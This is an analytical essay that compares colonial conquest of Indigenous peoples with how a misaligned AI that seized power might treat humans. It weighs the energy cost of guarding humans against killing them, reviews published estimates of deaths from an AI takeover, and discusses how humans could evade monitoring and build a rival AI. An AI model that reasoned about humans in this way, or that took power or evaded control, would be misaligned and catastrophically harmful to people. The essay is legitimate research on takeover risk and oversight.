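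*Institutional Drift, Property Rights, and Economic Development* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) found that Indigenous communities in Canada that had signed historical treaties had incomes about $7,000 a person lower in 2016 than similar communities that had not. Their incomes had differed little between 1913 and 1939. The gap opened after 1982, when the constitution recognized Aboriginal rights and courts began to strengthen claims to land that nobody had signed away. Communities without treaties gained bargaining power from the courts, long after any of them could have threatened Canada with war.

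### When did fighting help?

The table sets out the main cases.

| People | What they could fight with | What they got | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakota, 1868 | Horses, knowledge of the country and strong allies | A large reservation and the closing of the Bozeman Trail | Nearly nine years |
| Lakota, 1876–77 | The same, but many people now depended on rations | Rations, in exchange for the Black Hills and hunting rights | They never got the Black Hills back |
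| Trelawny Town Maroons, 1739 | Marksmen and hills that were hard to attack | Freedom, land and partial self-government | 57 years |
| Trelawny Town Maroons, 1795–96 | The same, against a much larger force | A promise that they could stay in Jamaica | A few months |
| Moriori, 1835 | Greater numbers, but no guns or experience of war | No terms | Slavery lasted until 1863 |

Fighting helped most when conquest was expensive and the dominant power did not badly want what the weaker people had. In Jamaica, the British wanted safe plantations more than they wanted the hills held by Cudjoe's Maroons, and in 1868 the United States could do without the Bozeman Trail. But the United States was willing to fight a much larger war for the Black Hills after gold was found there, so a similar Lakota victory in 1876 endangered the Lakota instead of protecting them.

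A people could sometimes stay on its land without fighting if few others wanted it. In the late 1830s American officials pressed Native communities in Michigan to move west. Most refused, and only about 650 of roughly 8,000 people left. The rest were probably able to stay because settlers wanted that land less than land further south. In Georgia, where there was gold and good farmland, the army forced the Cherokee out.

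Once the Lakota depended on government food, they were less able to fight back. Officials could then take their guns and horses at much less risk, but still feared them enough to want to. The killing at Wounded Knee in 1890 showed that this fear outlasted the Lakota's ability to fight. Disarming was also dangerous for the Maroons, because Walpole's promise to them was broken once they had given up their defences.

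The Moriori had almost no capacity to resist and suffered the worst losses in the table. But their invaders were about 900 people looking for a new home, not an empire with plenty of land elsewhere. A richer power might have left them alone, or taken the islands without enslaving anyone.

### Who ends up fighting?

Many peoples fight because someone is already taking their land, and they may lose it whether or not they resist. A simple comparison of peoples who fought with those who did not could therefore make resistance look much more dangerous than it is.

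Suppose there are a hundred peoples, and half of them live on land that settlers badly want. In that half, 40 fight and 12 of them (30 percent) keep their land, while 10 stay peaceful and 1 (10 percent) keeps its land. In the other half, 10 fight and 9 (90 percent) keep their land, while 40 stay peaceful and 32 (80 percent) keep theirs. Fighting raises the chance of keeping land in both halves, yet overall 42 percent of the peoples who fight keep their land, compared with 66 percent of those who stay peaceful.

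The bias can also make resistance look safer than it was. Leaders who expect to lose may decide not to fight, in which case the peoples who do fight were already the strongest and might have won good terms by threats alone. A study of treaties also leaves out peoples destroyed before they could sign one, including any destroyed because they resisted.

Other cases suggest that the ability to fight back can endanger a weaker people. In 1904 the Herero rose against German rule in what is now Namibia and killed more than a hundred settlers. The German commander, Lothar von Trotha, drove them into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man they found inside the colony. Most of the Herero died. They were in a very dangerous position because they could hurt the colony badly but could not deter Germany from waging war.

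Trelawny Town and Accompong come closer to a fair comparison, because they were neighbours with the same treaty and similar terrain. Trelawny Town fought the government in 1795 and lost its home, while Accompong helped the government and kept its own. But Accompong had a treaty only because Maroons had fought for one in the 1730s.

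## Would an AI find it cheaper to guard humans or to kill them?

In 1796 Jamaica's government removed the threat it saw in several hundred Maroons by shipping them off the island. A dominant AI that feared surviving humans might have eight billion of them to deal with, and probably nowhere convenient to send them. Soares's argument that it would kill them relies on the premise that killing people is easier than supervising them. Whether that is true depends partly on how much energy and machinery each takes, so rough estimates can help answer the question.

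The answer seems to change as the AI gains resources. Guarding everyone would take a large share of what an AI had just after taking power, but only a tiny share once it could collect much of the sun's energy.

### People who try to defeat their guards

An AI could monitor people, or it could leave them alone and make all its own machines strong enough to withstand any superintelligence people built next. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks taking people apart for materials would probably be easier than either.

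Monitoring is hard because it fails if people hide even one dangerous project from the guards. People could also learn what attracts attention and teach their children to avoid it. If the guards were all copies of one program, they would share its blind spots, and a trick that fooled one might fool them all at once.

Shulman replied to Soares that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person. The AI would not have to invent anything to do this, because it would already be using the same software and robots everywhere else. He thinks that running the police would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. A human body runs on about 100 watts and a brain on about 20, so five guards that thought as efficiently as a brain would use about as much energy as the person they were watching. The guards would also all speak the language of the people they policed,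 unlike Steele's policemen among the Blackfoot on the prairies.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he thought even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on the problem and leave humanity with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it. Neither he nor Shulman showed a calculation.

The one-in-a-billion chance that guarded humans still cause serious inconvenience matters more than the trillionth of its resources the AI would spend guarding them. If the chance were exactly one in a billion and the inconvenience meant losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be a billionth of its resources, a thousand times what it spent on guards. Christiano puts both figures well below these limits, and a serious inconvenience need not be a total loss, so the AI could expect to lose far less overall. But he gives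 no period for the one-in-a-billion chance, and a risk that recurred every year would add up unless it kept falling.

Shulman also said that Soares shouldn't tell people they would die if he really expected something milder. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say so if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", but he thinks that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that he meant people who received a small share of the AI's resources, and that the AI would have to give up little to spare them both the confinement and the low technology.

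The two were partly arguing about different questions. Soares was explaining what an AI would do if it cared nothing for humans, and he said several times that he was not trying to prove it wouldn't care. He also said he was not highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future somewhere, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer.

### The energy bill at two dates

If the AI used one kilowatt to guard each person, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, or 8 trillion watts. One kilowatt is ten times what a person's body uses, and roughly what one high-end AI chip has needed in recent years. The world's power stations currently produce about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so guarding alone would take more than twice as much electricity as they produce now. The AI would also need billions of chips, and robots to act on the chips' output.

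The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the AI could collect all of that, the same 8 terawatts would be about 2 parts in 100 trillion of its supply, or about a fiftieth of the trillionth in Christiano's estimate. If it used the whole trillionth, it would have nearly 48 kilowatts for guarding each person.

The AI would not have to enclose the sun before guarding became affordable.

| Energy the AI controls | Amount, in terawatts | Share needed for guarding everyone |
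|---|---|---|
| Today's electricity supply | 3.5 | About 230 percent |
| The same after ten doublings | About 3,600 | About 0.2 percent |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 174,000 | About 1 part in 22,000 |
| The sun's whole output | About 380 trillion | About 2 parts in 100 trillion |

The AI would reach the second row in ten years if it doubled its electricity supply every year, or in ten months if it doubled it every month. Until then, it could save energy by using more efficient guards or guarding fewer people. At 20 watts per person, guarding everyone would take 0.16 terawatts, about 5 percent of today's electricity. If only one person in a thousand needed a full kilowatt, the AI would need 8 gigawatts, or about 0.2 percent. The early figure therefore depends heavily on whom and what the AI would have to watch.

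Even for an AI that had enclosed the sun, guarding people would take only a small part of the energy needed to keep them alive on Earth. The planet receives a little under half a billionth of the sun's light, and letting that light through would mean giving up about 22,000 times as much energy as the AI used to guard everyone. An AI willing to let that light through would have no reason to kill people to save the energy used to guard them.

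### Insecure and secure AI

An AI that has taken power is insecure if people or other AIs could still realistically take that power back, and secure once it is so far ahead that they couldn't. An insecure AI has more reason to kill people, because it has few guards, it needs its electricity for growth or fighting, and a single undetected project could be enough to overthrow it.

An AI also risks more by trying to kill people in its first months, when it might depend on them to run power stations and mines. A plague that killed half of them would stop the machines and leave the survivors with no reason not to fight back. The temptation to kill is therefore greatest after the AI's robots can replace human workers but before it can watch everyone. That interval might be short, because the factories that build robot miners could presumably build robot guards as well.

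Soares's other views tend to shorten this period of insecurity further. He told Christiano that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, that AI would soon be secure, and fear of a rival would no longer be a good reason to kill anyone. Soares's argument would then depend mainly on the AI's indifference and its wish for materials. Christiano gives more weight to a drawn-out conflict among AIs, which would leave each of them insecure for longer.

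*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, describes another way the insecure period could last. The first AIs able to do research without human help might be no better than people at making a superintelligence safe, even for themselves, so influential groups of them might stop anyone from building one, possibly for decades. These AIs would think faster than humans and could copy themselves easily, but they would have no overwhelming advantage in a conflict with people who had their own AIs. The essay places most of the risk of extinction in this period. A commenter thought such a pause unlikely and expected any real AI to go ahead with building a superintelligence.

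The essay expects a secure AI to let humanity live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, though with no prospect of getting more. It argues that people mistreat farm animals, and once mistreated conquered populations, as a side effect of getting something useful out of them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to mistreat them. This explanation fits forced labour, but it doesn't fit the Lakota's loss of the Black Hills, which did not happen because anyone needed their work.

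### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AIs that people cannot trust. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Redwood published in September 2025, he guessed what would happen to people if misaligned AI took over. On average, he expected about half of the people alive at the time to die. He gave about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, which he defined as the takeover causing every human to be dead within 300 years. He also counted people as dead if an AI changed them against their will into very different people. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

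He divided the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable or uses people's land and materials | 15 percent | About 30 percent of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or drastically alter them | 4 percent | 8 percent chance that many people die |
| Killing to take power or keep it | 5 percent | About 25 percent of people die on average |

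The estimates for killing to take or keep power assume that industrial growth has not already caused extinction. The averages overlap, so they do not add up to his total.

Fear of a rival AI belongs in the last row, but Redwood Research gives no separate number for it. The row also includes plagues an AI releases to take over, and deaths in failed takeover attempts by other AIs. Greenblatt mentions an AI that has won without gaining full control, is still at least slightly threatened by humans, and improves its odds by exterminating most of them, which is close to Soares's argument about clever antagonists. Even if fear of a rival AI accounted for the whole row, it would add only about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, though it could explain a large share of the deaths.

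The estimate for industrial growth depends on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would probably lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano had also guessed a month rather than a year, and put the whole gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people into them and continue expanding.

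A very small wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. Greenblatt thought it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have one. It might care slightly about humans because of its training, or expect some other power, such as an alien civilization it met later, to pay for their survival. He then allowed a 20 percent chance that such a small motive would fail in practice, which leaves nearly 70 percent. It could fail in three main ways:

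- The AI might be impatient, so that even a month's delay seemed expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a slower pace.
- The AI might never get round to it, as human organizations rarely do a good job of tiny priorities unrelated to their other work.

The third has a precedent on the reservations. The Lakota beef ration at Pine Ridge was cut by a fifth, even though keeping it at its old level would have cost Congress little.

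Greenblatt does not expect a tiny motive to spare people to save many of them from an AI that is killing to win or keep power. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people should accept at most a one-in-a-billion extra chance of losing everything. If its position were insecure and it thought that sparing them raised that chance by 1 in 10,000, the added risk would be 100,000 times the most it should accept. A mildly kind AI could therefore kill people whom it would have been happy to keep alive a few years later.

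In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the 50 percent figure to perhaps 20 percent, and his 2025 estimate lies between the two. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 percent.

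### Who expects more deaths?

A reader who commented on the notes from Redwood Research accepted most of the reasoning but gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care about people even a little, and a 1 percent chance that it would care because of its training. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI value actual humans, they would probably have done well enough to prevent a takeover. The reader thought a botched attempt would be more likely to produce crude simulated people who praise the AI all day.

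If the AI has a 15 percent chance of caring about people, and Greenblatt's 20 percent chance of failure still applies, people have a 12 percent chance of surviving the AI's industrial growth because of that motive. Greenblatt puts that chance at 70 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the AI's motives, and little of it is about the resources needed to guard people.

It is hard to make an AI care about people in a way they would recognize. But developers can fail at this only partly, so an AI that took over for its own ends could still have picked up some reluctance to kill. Even if that reluctance was too weak to stop the takeover, the AI might accept a month's delay to avoid killing people. Nobody has good evidence for putting the probability of this as low as 1 percent or as high as 85 percent.

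Another reader expected nearly 90 percent of people to die after a takeover, partly because people would fight back if, for example, the oceans began to boil. The reader thought people would usually either defeat the AI early or be exterminated because they were a danger to it. This is a good argument about an AI whose control is insecure. An AI with secure control and several guards for each person could probably move everyone into shelters without a war, before the oceans began to boil.

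### A reason to pay anything at all

An AI with no wish to keep people would not do so just because it took few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. A truly indifferent AI would gain nothing from keeping people, so even a trillionth of its resources would be too much to spend on them.

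Christiano thinks the question therefore depends mainly on the AI's small preferences. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on odd goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks an AI could easily have a slight concern for humans, and that might be enough for it to keep them alive. But an AI could also slightly dislike having people around, and acting on that would take just as few resources.

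Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he expects it to replace the original humans with an improved version, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but might end up removing the suffering of wild animals and changing the scenery to suit their taste.

The answer would also depend on whether an AI measures what it gives up as a share of its resources or as an absolute amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilization from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, so a billionth of them would be four. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for humans might readily give up four galaxies, but one that valued humanity at a fixed amount, say a single galaxy, would not. The two could behave identically while they had few resources, then treat people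 in opposite ways once they had many.

A commenter under the essay called its hopeful outcome fragile, because people would die out if they were worth slightly less to the AI and would have some real power if they were worth slightly more. Another doubted that AIs trained on human writing would be more considerate than humans had been to indigenous peoples and to the species they drove extinct. The essay's author agreed that its argument fails unless AIs value humanity at least a little. The author thinks such an AI might feel about humanity as people would about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which they would not want to see die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe.

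An AI afraid of a rival would worry about whether keeping humans was "completely safe". That condition is demanding, but the AI could meet it without guards. Greenblatt thinks that scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, less than preserving the Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concedes that a sufficiently stingy AI could instead keep some genetic data and a copy of the internet, and recreate humanity when it was convenient. Everyone now alive would be dead, though the AI would in a sense have preserved humanity, and nobody would be there to build a rival until it chose to bring people back.

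## What would an AI have to restrict to stop humans building a rival?

An AI that left people alive on Earth could try to keep them from building a rival by taking away AI chips and the factories that make them. That alone would change most people's lives fairly little. But better methods can reduce the number of chips a rival needs, so the AI might eventually have to control what people study, teach and discuss as well.

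### What a rival would need

Building modern AI takes computing power, data and algorithms, the methods that turn the other two into a capable model. Computing power requires chips, factories to make them, data centres to house them, and electricity. The whole process also depends on people with rare skills.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) considers how governments could find most of these things. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence. The paper measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

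| What a rival would need | How easy it is to find | How easy it is to take away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Very easy, since a few plants make most of the best chips | Easy, and rebuilding them would probably take many years |
| Large data centres | Easy above 100,000 H100s, and probably above 10,000 | Easy |
| Small clusters of chips | Unclear at 1,000 H100s, and hard below 100 | Easy once somebody finds them |
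| Electricity | Easy for power stations, hard for one small cluster's share | Easy to cut off, but people need it for everything else |
| Algorithms and data | Easy, because so much is public | Almost impossible, because there are too many copies |
| Skilled people | Fairly easy for the few thousand at leading companies | Possible, but they may already have taught others |

Chip factories are the best target. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An AI that seized a few dozen buildings could stop nearly all production of advanced chips, and the chips people already had would gradually wear out.

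Small clusters are much harder to find. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 16 H100s use about as much electricity as two electric cars charging at home, which would not stand out in an ordinary neighbourhood.

The number of people the AI would have to watch depends on how much skill a rival project needs. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and they think a few hundred of them are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

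### Taking only the machines

Under a narrow regime, the AI would close the advanced chip factories, collect every AI chip it could find and otherwise leave people alone. People could still farm, travel, hold elections, print newspapers and argue about anything, including how to build a superintelligence.

People's phones and laptops would fail one by one, and their replacements would depend on which chips the AI banned. The MIRI draft classes a chip as advanced if it uses a manufacturing process that the industry reached in about 2011 or later, but for ordinary chips of this kind it restricts only sales to countries outside the treaty. If an AI banned all such chips, people could still make computers about as good as those of 2010, which could handle hospital records, airline bookings and some quite good video games.

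The fastest supercomputer of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, would have been too slow to train a modern AI by today's methods. It did about 2.6 quadrillion operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the upper limit for most of Anthropic's recent models, would have taken it about 1,200 years.

The AI could also let people use better machines in places it controlled, much as Reed wanted to lend shotguns back to hunters after 1885. The MIRI draft has a similar arrangement for small clusters, whose owners might have to move the chips into a monitored data centre but could keep using them remotely.

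### How humans would police one another

Nobody has tried to restrict a whole species' technology, but several people who fear superintelligence have worked out how governments could police one another. Their plans give some idea of how intrusive an AI's restrictions might have to be.

Under the MIRI draft, governments would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released at the end of 2024, used about three times that many. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could use only methods on an approved list.

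Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into registered sites, where inspectors would continuously check how the owners were using the chips. If the inspectors could not tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected secret site once the United States and China had agreed to inspect it, and in the meantime officials could search anyone leaving. As a last resort, members could hack an illegal project or bomb its chips, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

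Much of this has precedent. American nuclear power plants have resident government inspectors, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector present. People who don't work with AI chips might hardly notice this part of the treaty.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely more on threats. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, using methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and recommend building data centres far from cities and being open about what happens in them. They also want governments to track high-end chips, much as governments track the materials for nuclear weapons.

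Daily life under this arrangement would be normal for nearly everyone unless deterrence failed. But a state can only sabotage a project it has found. The threats are also mutual, which gives each state a reason to be careful, but after a takeover only the AI could make them.

The MIRI plan is in tension with the view of Soares, MIRI's president, that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them. If governments that distrust one another could hold back superintelligence for decades, an AI far more capable than any government should be able to do it too. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because Scher and colleagues say that their treaty might fail, and killing people could be easier even if monitoring works. But Scher and colleagues' work is evidence that monitoring is feasible, and they have every reason to look for its weaknesses.

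### Restricting research

The treaty would not rely on controlling chips alone, because researchers could keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked in the field and keep track of where they were employed.

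Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods that could help to enforce such a ban. Some are mild, such as training courses and better record-keeping. Others are close to ordinary police work:

- Governments would pay informers and offer asylum to their families.
- Agents would pose as recruiters for secret projects to catch anyone willing to join.
- Inspectors would search homes, files and computers under international warrants.
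- Researchers and officials would take lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable.
- Software on researchers' work computers would monitor what they did.
- Researchers at high-risk organizations would submit their plans before starting work and their results before publishing them.

A dominant AI that adopted all of these measures would be restricting teaching, employment and private life. A mathematics teacher could explain how to multiply matrices but might need approval for a lesson on using them to train a neural network. A former employee of an AI company would have to report every new job and answer questions about how he spent his evenings. If a stranger offered to pay him well for help with a few old graphics cards, he would have to consider whether the stranger was working for the AI.

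Both MIRI documents recommend privacy safeguards, and neither proposes confining people to a district or reading everyone's letters. An AI might do these things if it thought that researchers could otherwise pass on ideas in person or by post. But it might also be able to monitor people less obtrusively than human police could. Scher suggests automated reviewers that would examine a company's code and report only violations, so that no human inspector had to see its secrets.

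Scher warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression. The treaty lets accused countries dispute a charge and has a council to review whether an attack was justified, but people living under a dominant AI could appeal only to the AI.

### Why a fixed limit would have to tighten

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, according to the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra computing power adds, they compared models that the same developer had trained in the same way but at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods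 and data.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster the treaty would allow, would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 operations. The table combines these figures for a model that needs 10^26 operations at the start.

| Years later | Operations needed if they fall threefold a year | Operations needed if they fall sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s at the sixfold rate |
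|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 5 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |

At the sixfold rate, training the model would take fewer than 10^24 operations in the third year, so the treaty's ban on larger runs would no longer cover it. People could then train it in under a year on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. To keep the original margin of 200 years, the AI would have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about a fourteenth of one H100, which is roughly the power of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues expect that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

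Even the computers of 2010 would not remain safe for an AI to leave unrestricted. After three years of sixfold gains, Tianhe-1A, a supercomputer from that year, could train the model in about six years.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found rates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year, depending on which model family they used. At the lowest rate, the AI would never have to tighten its limit, while at the highest, after three years, 16 H100s could train the model in less than a day.

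The starting figure of 10^26 is realistic for a leading model, though not necessarily for a superintelligence. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its recent leading models with no more than that, and many with considerably less. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" in *backslashN's Shortform* for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter pointed out that the disclosure concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones may have used more.

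Some people already want limits on computing power that can be tightened. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic once supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Models above that threshold would be regulated, not banned, but the company's reasoning is similar, since it thinks the higher threshold could miss some quite capable models.

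A limit on what a model can do would not have to shrink in this way. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to pace themselves partly by how well their models predict text. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and the builders of a secret rival would not hand it over for testing. An AI worried about hidden projects would probably still have to rely on counting chips.

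The AI would know how much computing power its own makers had used, and it could work out how far better methods might reduce that amount. People drafting a treaty have to guess how much a superintelligence needs.

### Would progress stop if research stopped?

The sixfold estimate comes from years when rich companies employed thousands of researchers and gave them huge numbers of chips. After a takeover, those companies might no longer exist. Scher guesses that a ban with prison sentences would cut effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the three years of gains in the table would take between 30 and 300 years.

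Small projects might also benefit less from new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and are valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. Three such techniques would make the small run about 1.3 times as efficient and the large one 64 times. People hiding 16 chips in a garage might therefore fall far behind the rates in the table. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test how much scale matters.

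Some progress also seems likely despite a ban. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no reliable way to find all the clusters of that size. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. A few people who kept working despite the ban could, with one good idea, undo the effect of several years of gradually tightened restrictions.

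Survivors might not have to do the research themselves. AI companies are automating their own research, and survivors with a copy of a capable model could use it to develop better algorithms. A model is easier to hide than a team of scientists, any of whom might inform on the others. The dominant AI would then have to search for copies of old models as well as for chips and people.

The counterargument is probably right that a ban would slow progress a great deal, but it assumes that the AI has already restricted research. To keep its limit on chips fixed, the AI would have to stop people from finding better ways to use them.

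Officials on the Plains had the same difficulty. They could count and confiscate guns and horses, but they could not confiscate what people knew, and even their bans on ceremonies did not stop people from gathering to pass it on. An AI would be much better at watching people than an Indian agent with a ration list, but its task would be harder because it would need to know what people were discussing as well as where they were.

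If the AI took more computers at the start, it could wait longer before restricting ideas. People need chips to test most ideas about AI, and without any they might develop a good deal of theory but be unable to build a rival. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make a superintelligence. They preferred to keep the chips and monitor them because they are so useful to people. An AI that cared only about its own safety would give little weight to that usefulness. It might ban every computer more powerful than a pocket calculator and then let people teach whatever they liked.
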